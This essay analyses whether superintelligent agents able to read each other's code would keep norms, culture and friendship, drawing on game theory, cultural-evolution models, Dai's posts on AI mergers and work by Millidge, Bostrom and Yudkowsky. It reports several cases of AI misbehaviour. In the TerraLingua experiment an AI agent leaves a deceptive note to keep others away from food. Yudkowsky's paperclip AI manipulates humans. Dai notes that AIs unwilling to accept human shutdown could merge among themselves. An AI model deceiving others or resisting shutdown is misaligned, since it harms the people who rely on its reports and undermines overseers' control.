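The Cooperation coalition deals with this by taking from anyone who shares with selfish players, including Generous. Chivalry instead protects Generous by taking from anyone who would take from it. A player who takes from a generous player gains 0.68, but loses 3.43 for every Chivalry player who then refuses to share. Exploiting generous players is therefore worthwhile only if they outnumber Chivalry players by more than five to one.

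The two rules are incompatible, even though both reward cooperators and punish selfish players. Chivalry punishes the coalition for taking from Generous, and the coalition counts anyone who won't share with it as selfish. When a Chivalry player meets a coalition member, each takes everything on its turn. Together they get 8.2 over the two rounds, when they could have had 13.7 by sharing.

Glass then modelled populations in which the strategies that earned more became more common. He started from 2,000 random mixes of the nine strategies and made selection strong, so that small differences in earnings had large effects. In 79.6% of cases, the population ended up split evenly between Mirror, the coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous all but died out. In the other 20.4%, Mirror made up 30% of the population, Chivalry 19%, and Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous 17% each,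 while the coalition nearly disappeared.

The outcome depended mostly on how common the two rival rules were at the start. Chivalry needed a starting share of about 10 percentage points plus 1.3 times the coalition's share, or about 23% if the coalition started at 10%. The coalition has the advantage in a balanced mix because it takes from more of the players who share with it. Under strong selection, this raises its odds against Chivalry about twentyfold in the first step, before Chivalry's punishments can do much harm.

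Chivalry won even less often when Glass changed the assumptions. If the people choosing strategies gave everyone's welfare even about 10% weight, rather than considering only their own payoff, the populations always ended with the coalition's rule. Chivalry could sustain itself only when a share was worth more than four times what the giver gave up, which in this game requires a sum of at least about 26.

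Nearly everyone shares with everyone else in both final populations, and their total welfare differs by only 0.3%. Glass suggests that a first meeting between two civilisations could go wrong in this way, with each side punishing the other over a small difference between their moral codes. He adds that the all-or-nothing choice exaggerates the damage. If players could punish by giving a smaller share, disagreements like this would waste less than a tenth as much.

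These results are evidence that norms would still be useful. The players could read each other's strategies and still needed rules about third parties to keep exploiters from returning. They also enforced those rules on one another. If a player in the first population began sharing with everyone, the coalition's members, who make up a third of that population, would give it nothing. But an individual could do very well without such a rule. Mirror's choice depends only on how the other player would treat it, and it came first in the tournament and did well in both populations.

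The exact percentages mean less, because Glass, the sole author, picked the nine strategies by hand and notes that adding one more could move the boundary between the two outcomes. The 79.6% is a share of random starting mixes, so it doesn't measure how likely real agents are to adopt the coalition's rule.

The judge, a language model, also affected the results. Mirror's rule doesn't determine what two Mirror players do when they meet, and the judge chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the judge on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a strategy was subsidising selfish players. Language models may share a preference for reciprocity learned from human writing, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

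### Norms among agents that never meet

Andrew Critch thinks norms would matter more among agents that reason about each other. His essay *acausal normalcy* (2023) is about civilisations too far apart to communicate. Each might still work out what the other wants and provide it, expecting the other to do the same. This is called *acausal trade*.

Critch argues that separate trades with particular partners would be a poor use of this ability. It takes less effort to work out what a great many civilisations would approve of and do that, since they might all reward it. A group of 1,000 agents would need 499,500 separate deals to cover every pair, whereas a single rule could cover them all. A rule can also protect outsiders from the side effects of other people's deals.

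It may seem circular for everyone to follow a norm because everyone else will. Critch answers with a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone follows the norm, and again write □x for "there is a proof of x". Suppose the agents follow the norm whenever they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. It follows that everyone does follow the norm:

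1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, then it is true whether or not there is a proof of it.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because line 1 turns any proof of x into a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, because this is how the agents work.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because we have just proved line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This is shorter than the argument from Löb's theorem, because it doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself.

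The lemma shows that agents can agree on a norm by reasoning alone, but not which norm they will agree on. They could satisfy its condition even for an arbitrary rule, such as one about hats. Critch expects them to converge on respect for boundaries such as skins, fences, firewalls and national borders, with rules like getting someone's consent before entering their home. Beings of very different kinds have boundaries, so each could expect the others to think of such rules. This is plausible, but he leaves the full argument for another time. He also doubts that AI systems would discover and obey these norms automatically.

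In a comment, Wei Dai asked why the civilisations wouldn't combine all their values into a single set and pursue that instead. Critch replied that they would first need rules for merging. They would have to decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and what to do about a party that had exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share. This is a good answer, but they would need those rules only until they had merged.

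Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is less definite. He thinks advanced civilisations might develop "cosmic norms" by modelling each other's choices, but allows that they might act independently or work against each other. Even those in conflict might all prefer a norm that would end the fighting, as two countries at war might both want a strong arbitrator.

### What contracts leave out

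Agents that have made a deal may still need general rules, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves some situations out. Suppose the traders have agreed on how much salt and grain to exchange, and then the owner of the ford doubles the toll. Their contract doesn't settle who should pay the increase. Human traders might follow a norm of splitting unexpected costs equally, which would also cover a lame ox or a new tax.

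A defender of premise 3 can reply that capable agents would renegotiate. Binmore's account of human fairness supports this reply. He thinks people now use fairness norms mostly where they can't negotiate, or where negotiating would take more time or money than it's worth. In modern business, he notes, bargaining often replaces appeals to fairness. Agents that could think and communicate much faster than people would find it worthwhile to bargain over many matters that people consider too small.

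But the agents would have to communicate with each other, and that can take too long. A driver at the toll gate can't wait a week for an answer, and a message to another star takes years.

The prospect of renegotiating can also discourage useful precautions. Suppose the grain trader can spend 4 on a precaution that is certain to save 6 later. If he expects to split the saving equally when they renegotiate, he will get back 3 and lose 1, so he won't take the precaution. Under a standing rule that whoever pays for a precaution keeps the saving, he would gain 2. The traders could name this precaution in their contract, but a general rule also covers precautions that neither has thought of.

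They could, however, write that general rule into their own contract, making it a term of their deal rather than a norm. So incomplete contracts are a good reason for agents to have general rules, but a weaker reason for a whole community to share them. Shared rules are more useful between agents that have no contract. For example, brine from the salt trader's works might ruin the fields of farmers downstream who have never heard of her. To settle the matter by contract, she would have to bargain with every farmer, including those who haven't arrived yet.

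### Can a rule be a norm if nobody can break it?

Suppose the traders do share a rule against mixing mouldy grain with sound grain, and their programs make the rule impossible to break. The legal scholar Roger Brownsword would say they no longer have a norm. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), he distinguishes rules about what people ought to do from *technological management*, which limits what they can do.

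Brownsword imagines a golf club that buys carts for its older members. At first they keep the carts off the greens out of consideration for others. Later members are less careful, so the club introduces fines, then surveillance, and finally carts that will not drive onto a green. The greens are now safe, but members keep the carts off them because they have no choice, rather than because they should. The traders' programs are like the last set of carts. He worries that people surrounded by such devices would have little chance to do the right thing by choice.

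One reply is that norms can still govern which programs the traders choose. The grain trader's program can't cheat, but he could have submitted one that cheats. The other traders expect him to submit an honest program and will refuse to deal with him otherwise, which is a norm he can break. The golf club's members similarly chose to buy the carts. But this reply works only if agents have such a choice. If one maker had built every agent and none could alter its own code, the agents would have no such choice for a norm to govern.

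Bicchieri's definition suggests another reply, since a conditional preference requires only that an agent would stop following the rule if others stopped. A program may be unable to break a rule while others follow it, yet abandon the rule once they stop. DUPOC can't keep its salt once it proves that the other program will ship, but it keeps the salt if it finds no proof. This reply deals less well with normative expectations, because it seems odd to think that a program ought to ship when it can't do anything else.

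People of good character also find some acts impossible. A woman who could never bring herself to poison a well is surely still following a norm against it. Brownsword could answer that she refrains for a reason and would act differently if that reason no longer applied. The golf cart, by contrast, would stop at the edge of the green even if its driver were trying to reach a player who had collapsed there.

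An agent whose code weighs reasons would be more like the woman than the cart. But its code would be harder to verify, because other agents would have to establish how it judges which reasons justify an exception. Agents can therefore most easily prove that they will keep the rules that work most like Brownsword's carts. Where a rule needs judgement, an agent could still abuse the exceptions, and others would still have to enforce the rule.

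## Culture: learning from others when minds can be copied or merged

Norms are only a small part of what people learn from each other. The salt trader's parents taught her how to tell good brine from bad, never to cross the ford after two days of rain, and what to sing while loading the carts. What she learned about brine is knowledge her family accumulated over generations. Her caution at the ford is a rule of thumb, one of many habits that save her from working things out afresh. The song is expression. Inspection affects knowledge, habits and expression differently, whereas Premise 3 implies that agents who can inspect each other would have no use for any of them.

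### When learning from others pays

In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the men for two winters, and all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit have raised their children in the same region for at least 700 years.

*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) points out that many animals learn from each other, but mostly things each could have learned alone. A young monkey that follows its mother may end up eating what she eats just because she leads it to the same food. Skills like those of the Inuit, which nobody could invent alone, build up only if learners can start from what others already do.

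Boyd and Richerson worked out when the ability to copy would spread among animals that learn alone. Let δ be the chance that an animal discovers a useful skill by itself, and D the value of the skill. An animal that can copy watches n members of the previous generation. If any of them has the skill, it copies them at a cost of C_S. Otherwise it tries to learn alone, at a cost of C_I. With probability γ, the environment has changed and the old skill is useless. The ability to copy is worth having if it costs less than

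(1 − (1 − δ)^n)(1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S].

The first factor is the chance of seeing somebody worth copying, and the second is the chance that the skill still works. The part in square brackets is the gain from copying instead of trying alone.

Suppose D is 10, n is 10, γ is 0.1, learning alone reduces an animal's payoff by 2, and copying reduces it by 1. If 30% of animals discover the skill alone, the ability to copy is worth about 7. If 95% discover it, the ability is worth only 1.35, because most animals would have learned the skill anyway. If 1% discover it, the ability is worth about 0.9, because there is usually nobody to copy. Boyd and Richerson think this helps explain why cumulative culture is so rare in nature, since the first animals able to copy would find no accumulated skills worth copying.

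### Why pure imitators gain nothing

Copying can also spread without making the population better off. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with a model of an imaginary species. The model also applies to traders who must choose between two roads. Each year there is a 20% chance of landslides, after which either road is equally likely to be the good one. Knowing the good road is worth 10 more than guessing. A trader can find the good road by scouting, which reduces this gain by 4, to 6. Or she can pick a trader at random and take the road that trader took last year, without any reduction.

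Let p be the share of traders who copy, and u the yearly chance of landslides. A copier may be copying another copier, but the chain leads back to somebody who scouted. The chance that this happened τ years ago is p^(τ−1)(1 − p), and the chance of no landslides since then is (1 − u)^τ. After a landslide, the old news is no better than a guess. Adding up all the possibilities, a copier can expect

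10(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Copying earns 8 when almost nobody does it, compared with 6 for scouting, so more traders start to copy. If everybody copied, nobody would be looking at the roads, and copying would be worth nothing. The two methods do equally well when 62.5% of traders copy. Everyone then gets 6 on average, the same as if nobody had copied.

*Model 18* notes that this result became known as Rogers' paradox because it contradicts the common claim that culture benefits a population on average. Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model leaves out.

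The model leaves out judgement. *Rogers' paradox* describes the "critical social learner", which Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda added in 2007. According to *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved*, this learner copies first and learns for itself only when copying fails. Suppose the traders can tell whether there have been landslides since last year. They copy in four years out of five and scout in the fifth, so each gets 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 on average. All of them can do this at once, because the traders they copy were also right.

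### What exact copying and inspection change

Agents that can read each other's code and memory would find it easier to evaluate beliefs before copying them. The salt trader could see who had scouted the roads, when, and how carefully. She could also see if a belief about the roads had passed through ten copiers since anyone last checked them.

She could also tell whether somebody was trying to mislead her. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which AI agents search for food and leave written notes for others. One agent left a note claiming that food was scarce in the south. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it wanted to keep the others away and have a clear path for itself. Anyone who could read that reasoning would have known to ignore the note.

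But she can't learn from inspection whether there has been a landslide since the last scout came back, so somebody still has to go and look at the hills. With exact copying, one scout can serve everybody in the same year. If 1,000 traders split the scouting cost of 4, as customers might split the cost of an inspection, each pays 0.004 and keeps almost the full 10.

The same is true of knowledge in general. However intelligent an agent is, it can run only so many experiments and search for only so many proofs, and checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one. Agents would therefore gain by sharing their discoveries. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* reaches a related result for learners with limited mental resources in a complex environment. Those that can learn both alone and from others specialise, and social learning then raises the population's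 fitness. Superintelligent agents would have more resources but probably harder problems too, so premise 3 looks wrong about accumulated knowledge.

A defender of the premise can reply that a shared library of verified results is hardly a culture. That depends partly on how culture is defined. Rogers counts any behaviour as cultural if what people inherit by learning from each other influences it, which would include using the library. Boyd and Richerson are interested in differences between individuals that come from learning different things from others. If every agent copies the same library, it creates no such differences.

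A human apprentice sees part of what the master does, hears an explanation, and fills in the rest. Two apprentices of the same master may therefore end up with different methods, and one may be an improvement. An agent that copies the master's memory exactly gets the whole method without these accidental changes. It could still improve the method while solving its own problems, but others could then copy the improvement, and the difference would soon disappear.

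Exact copying would also change how agents pass on rules of thumb. People often pass on a rule without the reason for it, so others keep following it after the reason no longer applies. If the salt trader's program inherits the rule about the ford, it can also inherit the measurements behind it, and drop the rule once someone builds a bridge. An agent with enough computing power could work out the depth of the water each time and do without the rule. But no finite agent can calculate everything, so agents would probably always use rules of thumb for some decisions too small to be worth calculating.

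### How AI agents pass on what they learn

Recent experiments show what AI agents lose when they have to teach each other instead of copying. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small game worlds with hidden rules. A reference model almost never reached the goal without knowing the rules, but nearly always did when given a 300-character statement of them. Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left the next a note of at most 300 characters.

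All six models that Liu tested learned less in the chain, gaining 19% to 48% less from experience than the single agent did. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. The notes had room for the rules, but some rules took several lives to work out, and no agent in the chain had seen enough to do so. When an agent left out an observation it didn't understand, the next agent couldn't combine that observation with its own.

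Liu also tried giving each new agent the complete record of the earlier lives, using three of the models and the ten worlds where each model had lost the most. These agents did about as well as the one that had lived through everything, so teaching may add little among agents that can copy whole memories.

However, one agent can read the record of eight short games, whereas the complete record of a civilisation would be too long even for a superintelligent agent with other things to do. Somebody would have to summarise it and decide what mattered, which brings back some of the interpretation that the library seemed to lack. Liu's results suggest how to do this well. When the writer of each note could consult the full record instead of only the previous note and its own life, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss, even though each note was still limited to 300 characters.

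Agents can also develop traditions of their own. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to treat a sick alien. One agent could see and treat the patient, the other had the instructions, and every character they sent used up a second. With 2,000 seconds, they wrote in English and usually succeeded. With 150 seconds, and a chance to talk freely between rounds, the stronger models often invented codes. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote "@L12gA" for an instruction that takes nearly 30 words in English. Different runs produced different codes, even with the same model.

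After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one member of the pair. The newcomer could see up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers who had seen more rounds did better. They asked their partners what particular symbols meant, but less often when they could work out the meaning from the symbol's parts.

Some codes were much easier to learn than others. One GPT-5.4 team succeeded in 97% of rounds with a newcomer, compared with 85% when the original pair continued. An Opus 4.7 team succeeded in 55% of rounds with a newcomer, down from 94% with the original pair. Llama 3.3, a weaker model that never invented a code, could partly learn one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had developed.

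The newcomers had to learn by watching and asking only because the researchers hid the discussions from them. An agent that could read its partner's memory would have found the meaning of every symbol in it. But the pair would still have needed a code, because long messages would still have taken them time. Inspection would therefore have replaced watching and asking as the way to learn this piece of culture, but the agents would still have used it.

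*TerraLingua* studies culture across generations. Twenty agents, all using the same DeepSeek model, start in a world of 50 × 50 squares. They live for at most 100 time steps and can have offspring, and their notes can outlast them. In the standard version, agents wrote an average of 5.3 notes each. Some notes built on earlier ones. For example, a record of first meetings eventually led to a formal plan for sharing energy. When agents could write notes but nobody could read them, they wrote an average of 3.3 each, and groups showed less collective memory and less division of labour.

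On average, 41% of the agents in a community read its notes, compared with 6% of outsiders. The researchers counted exchanges of notes when deciding who belonged to which community, which explains part of this gap and weakens it as evidence of separate local traditions. The notes also didn't clearly help the agents survive. Populations lasted 1,671 steps on average when agents could read the notes and 2,251 when they couldn't, perhaps because they had less to think about. Each version was run only five times, so neither average is very precise.

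### Groups too far apart to keep up

Exact copying keeps a culture uniform only if the copies arrive before the originals have changed much. If some of the traders settle ten light-years away, their source code is ten years old when it reaches the traders at home, and any question about it takes another ten years to reach the settlers. If the settlers think a thousand times faster than people, they do as much thinking in each of those decades as a person could in 10,000 years.

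Rogers's model suggests that the two groups would probably still share their mathematics and physics but learn separately about whatever changes quickly, including each other. If a fact has a 20% chance of changing each year, news of it that is τ years old is worth 10 × 0.8^τ. That is 6.4 after two years, slightly better than the 6 from scouting, but only 1.1 after ten. A mathematical proof doesn't go out of date, and the receiver can check it.

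Their habits and forms of expression could drift apart even faster. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents developed different codes even though they started out identical and had the same task, much as separate groups of language models can settle on different names. Boyd and Richerson observe that human traditions branch similarly, so closely related populations share more features than distant ones.

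Agents that wanted to prevent this could lock part of their code before they separated. If the hardware made changes impossible, a ten-year-old report on the locked part would still be accurate. But neither group could correct a mistake in that part or adapt it to new conditions. They might accept that restriction for a few important rules, such as not attacking each other, but it would be hard to justify for customs such as singing the same songs.

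### Two agents that become one

Nearby agents could end their cultural differences altogether by merging. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the options for AIs that want to cooperate with those for companies, which can trade or merge. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but must keep their managers and staff working in the owners' interest.

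Two AIs could avoid that problem too, by building a third AI to replace them. Suppose each has a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number according to how good the agent thinks it is. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of the two functions. For the salt trader and the grain trader, the merger would have four steps:

1. They agree on what the successor will maximise and how much weight each trader's aims will have. Each has to check the other's aims and resources, because a trader who exaggerates could get more weight.
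2. They build the successor where both can watch. Each has to verify that it will pursue the agreed aim, and that nobody has tampered with the compiler or the chips.
3. They hand over everything they own. Each has to check that the other has kept nothing back.
4. They shut down. Each has to make sure that no copy of the other is still running.

Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI during its construction than to prove what code an existing one is running. This is plausible, since both traders see what goes into the machine. But they also have to work out what the code will do. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* points out that an agent can't fully understand another as powerful and complex as itself, whether that is a partner or its own successor. A short program is enough for one shipment, but a successor has to manage all the traders' affairs, so they would have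 to verify a whole agent.

The handover looks like the problem of Hume's two farmers, because whoever gives up their goods first seems to be at the other's mercy. The traders can deal with this by programming the successor to serve them both only once it has received everything from both. If the salt trader alone hands over her goods, the successor uses them just as she would have. She therefore risks little by going first, as long as she can trust the check that both have handed over everything.

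### When agents would refuse to merge

Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described cases in which this kind of merger would fail. One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a merged AI would have an 80% chance of success with paperclips and a 70% chance with staples. If the two aims had equal weight, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would get nothing and wouldn't agree to merge. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the merged AI would still put everything into one aim or the other.

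Both might accept a successor that tossed a coin, which would give one a 40% chance and the other a 35% chance. However, an agent that maximises a weighted average never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options. Dai concluded that two agents that are rational by the standard theory might agree to merge only if the merged agent isn't rational by that theory. They could also have the successor toss the coin once, before it has any aim, and then adopt the aim of whichever agent wins.

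In Dai's other example, the AIs have different beliefs. They find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which each could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree about what it is. If they stay separate, each will try its own combination, with an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merged into a successor that averaged their beliefs, it would give each combination a 45% chance. Trying either would then be worth only 1.35, less than the alternative, so the successor would try neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they don't merge. Agents that shared all their evidence might disagree less often, but Dai's two AIs disagree because they started from different assumptions, and sharing evidence may not resolve that.

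A more basic objection is that the agents may have no utility functions to average. A neural network's aims, so far as it has any, may be spread through the whole network. If the agents made a mistake in extracting their aims, they would hand everything they owned to an agent with different aims.

The agents could instead build a successor that contains both their networks and consults them under agreed rules. This doesn't require a utility function, but the successor would be more like a committee than a single agent, and its two members might keep learning from each other. A defender of merging could also argue that agents whose aims are easy to separate and combine would outcompete the rest. That could happen if merging brings large enough advantages, but it is a further prediction about which agents will exist.

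### Would there be a society left?

Dai suggested in 2008 that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live safely among much more capable robots if the robots kept the peace by law and applied the same law to human property. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that AIs able to merge by combining their aims would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

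If Dai is right, the argument about superintelligent societies needs a different conclusion. A single agent has nobody to make checked agreements with, so it wouldn't have even thin sociality. Premise 5, which is about the worth of a society without trust, norms or culture, wouldn't apply because there would be no society.

There are several reasons to think some agents would stay separate. The most secure is distance, because a message would take ten years to cross a mind spread over ten light-years. Human control could be another. Dai pointed out in a 2019 post that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. Agents might also fail to agree on the weights, for the same reasons they might fail to agree on a price.

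Dai also thought that merging might stop at two agents, at least if the agents couldn't build a joint successor and had to rewrite themselves to share one aim. Such agents might need a trusted third party to enforce the agreement, and the last two would have none. This argument is weaker if premise 2 is true, because the last two could then check each other.

Good contracts would make merging less attractive as well. Inspection makes it easier for agents to merge, but by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, programs that read each other can already sustain a wide range of deals without merging. A merger would save them the trouble of bargaining and checking each time, though the better they are at both, the less it would save.

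Even a merged agent might have something like a culture inside it. A very large mind would work on many problems at once, and its parts couldn't all read everything the others had learned. They would have to send each other summaries, and might develop shorthand for them, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents did when every character they used took time. Whether this would be culture depends on whether the parts are separate enough to count as agents that learn from one another.

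## Whether friendship, play and loyalty would outlast their usefulness

If some agents do stay separate, and inspection makes some of their practices unnecessary, then according to premise 4 they would drop those practices. But people often keep practices they no longer need, such as owning dogs that guard nothing or fishing when they could buy fish. Whether superintelligent agents would behave differently depends partly on why they had the practices in the first place.

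Friendship is a hard case because people find it useful and also want it for itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers tend to require that friends love each other in some way, that both acknowledge it, and that they have significant dealings with each other. Two agents that admired each other's source code but had no such dealings would not be friends in this sense.

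### How competition could produce kindness

The writer Scott Alexander worried that AIs able to copy themselves quickly would face Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until its members can barely support themselves. The AIs might then lose every value that didn't help them multiply. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a December 2025 talk, Millidge answers that humans evolved under this kind of competition and ended up with kindness and love.

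In Millidge's account, a group whose members cooperate can beat individuals who fight each other, so evolution favoured drives that hold groups together. Affection leads animals to help each other in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy stops any one of them from becoming too powerful for the rest to restrain. Play and curiosity make a learner explore. Human societies then developed ideas they could teach, such as honour, charity and duty. He thinks a rule like "thou shalt not steal" condenses a long calculation about how other people treat thieves. Since little of this is special to humans, he suggests that a society of AIs might arrive at similar values.

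He adds that this happens only if the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from cooperating, and memories of how others have behaved. AIs might not meet these conditions. If they could monitor each other's minds perfectly, they would cooperate more than people do, but would no longer need the many values that exist to prevent cheating. If they had enough computing power, they could work out in each case whether to cooperate, without general rules. Millidge thinks they would still have something like a civilisation, but its members would endlessly calculate the best time to defect, which might never come. If they could merge, they might combine their aims instead of cooperating as separate agents.

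Perfect monitoring would affect some of these drives much more than others. Anger at cheats would have little use. Affection would lose part of its use, because two traders could rely on an insurance contract that both can verify instead of a habit of helping each other in trouble. A binding contract could also replace loyalty, which here means staying with a partner when a stranger offers a slightly better price. A trader's loyalty makes it safe for her partner to buy a cart that is useful only for her salt, but a contract would also make that purchase safe. Curiosity would lose much less, since traders can't find out what is over the next hill by reading each other's code.

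Millidge also points out that fierce competition in the ocean has not led one species of plankton to displace all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. This is good evidence against a future of identical agents, but it doesn't show that diverse agents would be friendly, since plankton are not. His main evidence for kindness comes from the evolution of humans and other animals, none of which could read each other's minds.

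### Friendship as an end and as a strategy

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* objected that Millidge had treated two distinctions as one. The first is between agents that care about friendship for its own sake and agents that are friendly because it helps them get something else. The second is within the latter group, between agents that worked out long ago that friendliness is useful and now act on habit, and agents that work it out again each time.

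More computing power affects only whether an agent acts from habit or calculates afresh. The commenter thinks this difference hardly matters, because even ordinary people easily drop habits that stop being useful. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will change their gait at once in high heels. The commenter used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when someone suggested a better one. If the salt trader is friendly only out of habit, she will still abandon her partner, though perhaps a little later than if she calculated every time.

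The commenter thinks wanting friendship for its own sake is much more robust, but doubts that competition among capable AIs would lead to it. The commenter compares Millidge's argument to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's suggestion that an AI that wanted to get better at compressing its data would take up science and art, because both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI could do far better by encrypting long strings of zeros, so that they looked random, and then revealing the key. Similarly, friendship may be better than fighting without being the best way for capable agents to get what they want. They could cooperate and explore because they understood the benefits, without needing affection or curiosity. Our ancestors evolved such drives because they couldn't reliably work out the benefits for themselves.

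Premise 4 is therefore plausible for anything an agent does only as a means. Once the agent notices that a practice no longer helps, it has no reason to continue. But "work" in the argument means helping agents cope with ignorance, bind themselves, or choose among arrangements. An agent could want friendship even if friendship did none of this, just as people can want music.

### Predicting others without feeling for them

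Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Sympathetic Minds* gives a reason why humans might have sympathy and AIs might not. A brain is too complicated for a person to understand from scratch, so people predict each other by using their own brains as models. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. Sympathy goes further, because a sympathetic person is hurt by another's pain and pleased by their happiness. He suggests that sympathy was a short evolutionary step from empathy, since our ancestors already imitated the states of other brains in their own. Sympathy then helped them look after relatives and win allies.

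An AI could predict another mind without imitating it, by modeling that mind separately from any feelings of its own. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but is too weak to get them without human help. It would treat people as complicated machines with levers, some of which produce coins and some of which fire bullets. It might smile if that made people more helpful. Aliens without sympathy might likewise keep treaties for fear of reprisal, and even cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they would never be friends with anyone, including each other, and wouldn't feel that anything was missing.

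A reader of *Sympathetic Minds* replied in a comment that an AI unable to overpower humans would work with them, and both sides would gain. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, since a program in a program game can also cooperate without feeling anything for the other player. Agents that could read each other's code would have even less need to imitate each other's feelings to predict behavior.

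But all this concerns how agents come to have sympathy, while premise 4 is about whether they would keep it. AIs that learned from human writing might start with something like human attitudes. Millidge observes that language models already understand human values well because people have written so much about them. But a model could understand kindness without being kind, as the paperclip AI would.

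The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks the way developers train future AIs will probably make them ruthless from the start, unless someone finds a better method. He adds that this argument doesn't fully apply to today's language models. If he is right about later systems, premise 4 will hardly matter for friendship, because those systems will have no friendship to give up.

### A fondness that no longer pays

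Suppose the salt trader is an AI whose developers trained her by having her trade when traders could not read each other's code. The training strengthened whatever helped her earn more, so she became fond of her regular partners. She visits the grain trader and keeps trading with him even when strangers offer slightly better prices. This costs her 0.3 a month in lost time and missed bargains but saves her 0.4, because a partner who knows her well and expects to keep her business is less likely to cheat her.

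Then the traders gain perfect inspection. She can prove that the grain trader won't cheat her, so the friendship no longer saves her anything, and it still costs 0.3. If her training taught her only that visits are useful, she will stop visiting. If it taught her to value the friendship itself, at 0.5 a month, she is still 0.2 better off by her own standards and will keep visiting. Both versions of her would have behaved the same way before inspection, so he can only now find out which one he is dealing with.

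She could also edit her code to remove the fondness. Her later self would save 0.3 a month and wouldn't miss him. But she would decide by her present values, and by those she would be giving up something worth 0.5 to save 0.3. A father who loves his children has a similar reason to refuse a pill that would make him indifferent to them, even if it would save him money.

If the friendship cost more, say 0.7 a month, she would stop the visits, though she could still be fond of him. Bostrom mentions that some agents might survive competition only by permanently suppressing such inclinations. If suppressing her fondness was unpleasant, or if she kept visiting him anyway, she might prefer to be rid of it.

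Whether her friendship lasts also depends on exactly what she values. If she wants the pleasant feeling that friendship gives her, she could rewire herself to get it from counting sacks and skip the journey. Or training might have made her value something that usually goes with friendship, such as warm messages, which a simple program could send her all day. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* warns against assuming that AIs with roughly human values would do roughly what humans want. The best way to satisfy an aim is often extreme, and at the extremes two similar aims can require very different actions. A capable agent could reach those extremes in more ways than a person could.

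Others who can read her fondness can take advantage of it. Suppose she also gives the grain trader's payoff half the weight of her own, and they play the game of Chicken in which each trader's program either demands the larger share or yields. If he demands and she yields, she gets 1.5 and he gets 3.5, which is worth 1.5 + 3.5/2 = 3.25 to her. If both demand, they get 1 each, which is worth 1.5 to her. If he yields, yielding is worth 4.5 to her and demanding is worth 4.25. She therefore yields whatever he does. If he cares only about his own payoff and can read her values before he writes his program, he will demand and get the larger share.

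She could protect herself from exploitation by deleting her fondness, but she can also do it while staying as fond of him as before. If she acts before he has bound himself, she can submit a trading program that rejects any outcome worse for her than 3 each. Getting 3 each is worth 4.5 to her, more than any other outcome in the game.

### When competition would remove it

Even if no agent wants to give up friendship, friendly agents may become rare because others multiply faster. Bostrom calls this scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy games, jokes, love and friendship for their own sake because the desire for them helped their ancestors reproduce. In the future, the agents that reproduce most might be those that do dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom argues that we can't rule this out, but he doesn't predict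 that it will happen.

People still have many drives that no longer serve reproduction well, but Bostrom thinks this is temporary. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but few men do. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. These drives persist because technology has changed people's lives faster than evolution can adapt their desires. If technology and society stayed as they are now, Bostrom would expect people eventually to evolve a stronger wish for descendants, or perhaps an instinctive dislike of birth control.

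How long a costly practice lasts therefore depends on how quickly the agents that keep it reproduce. Suppose the salt trader earns 30 a month, so her friendship costs her 1% of her income. If traders spend all their income on making copies of themselves, and the copies have the same values, friendly traders make 1% fewer copies than the others. The ratio of friendly traders to others then halves every 69 generations and falls to a thousandth of its starting value after about 690. With human generations of 25 years, that would take more than 17,000 years. But Bostrom thinks a population of uploaded minds could double in days or less. If a generation lasted one day, the same decline would take less than two years.

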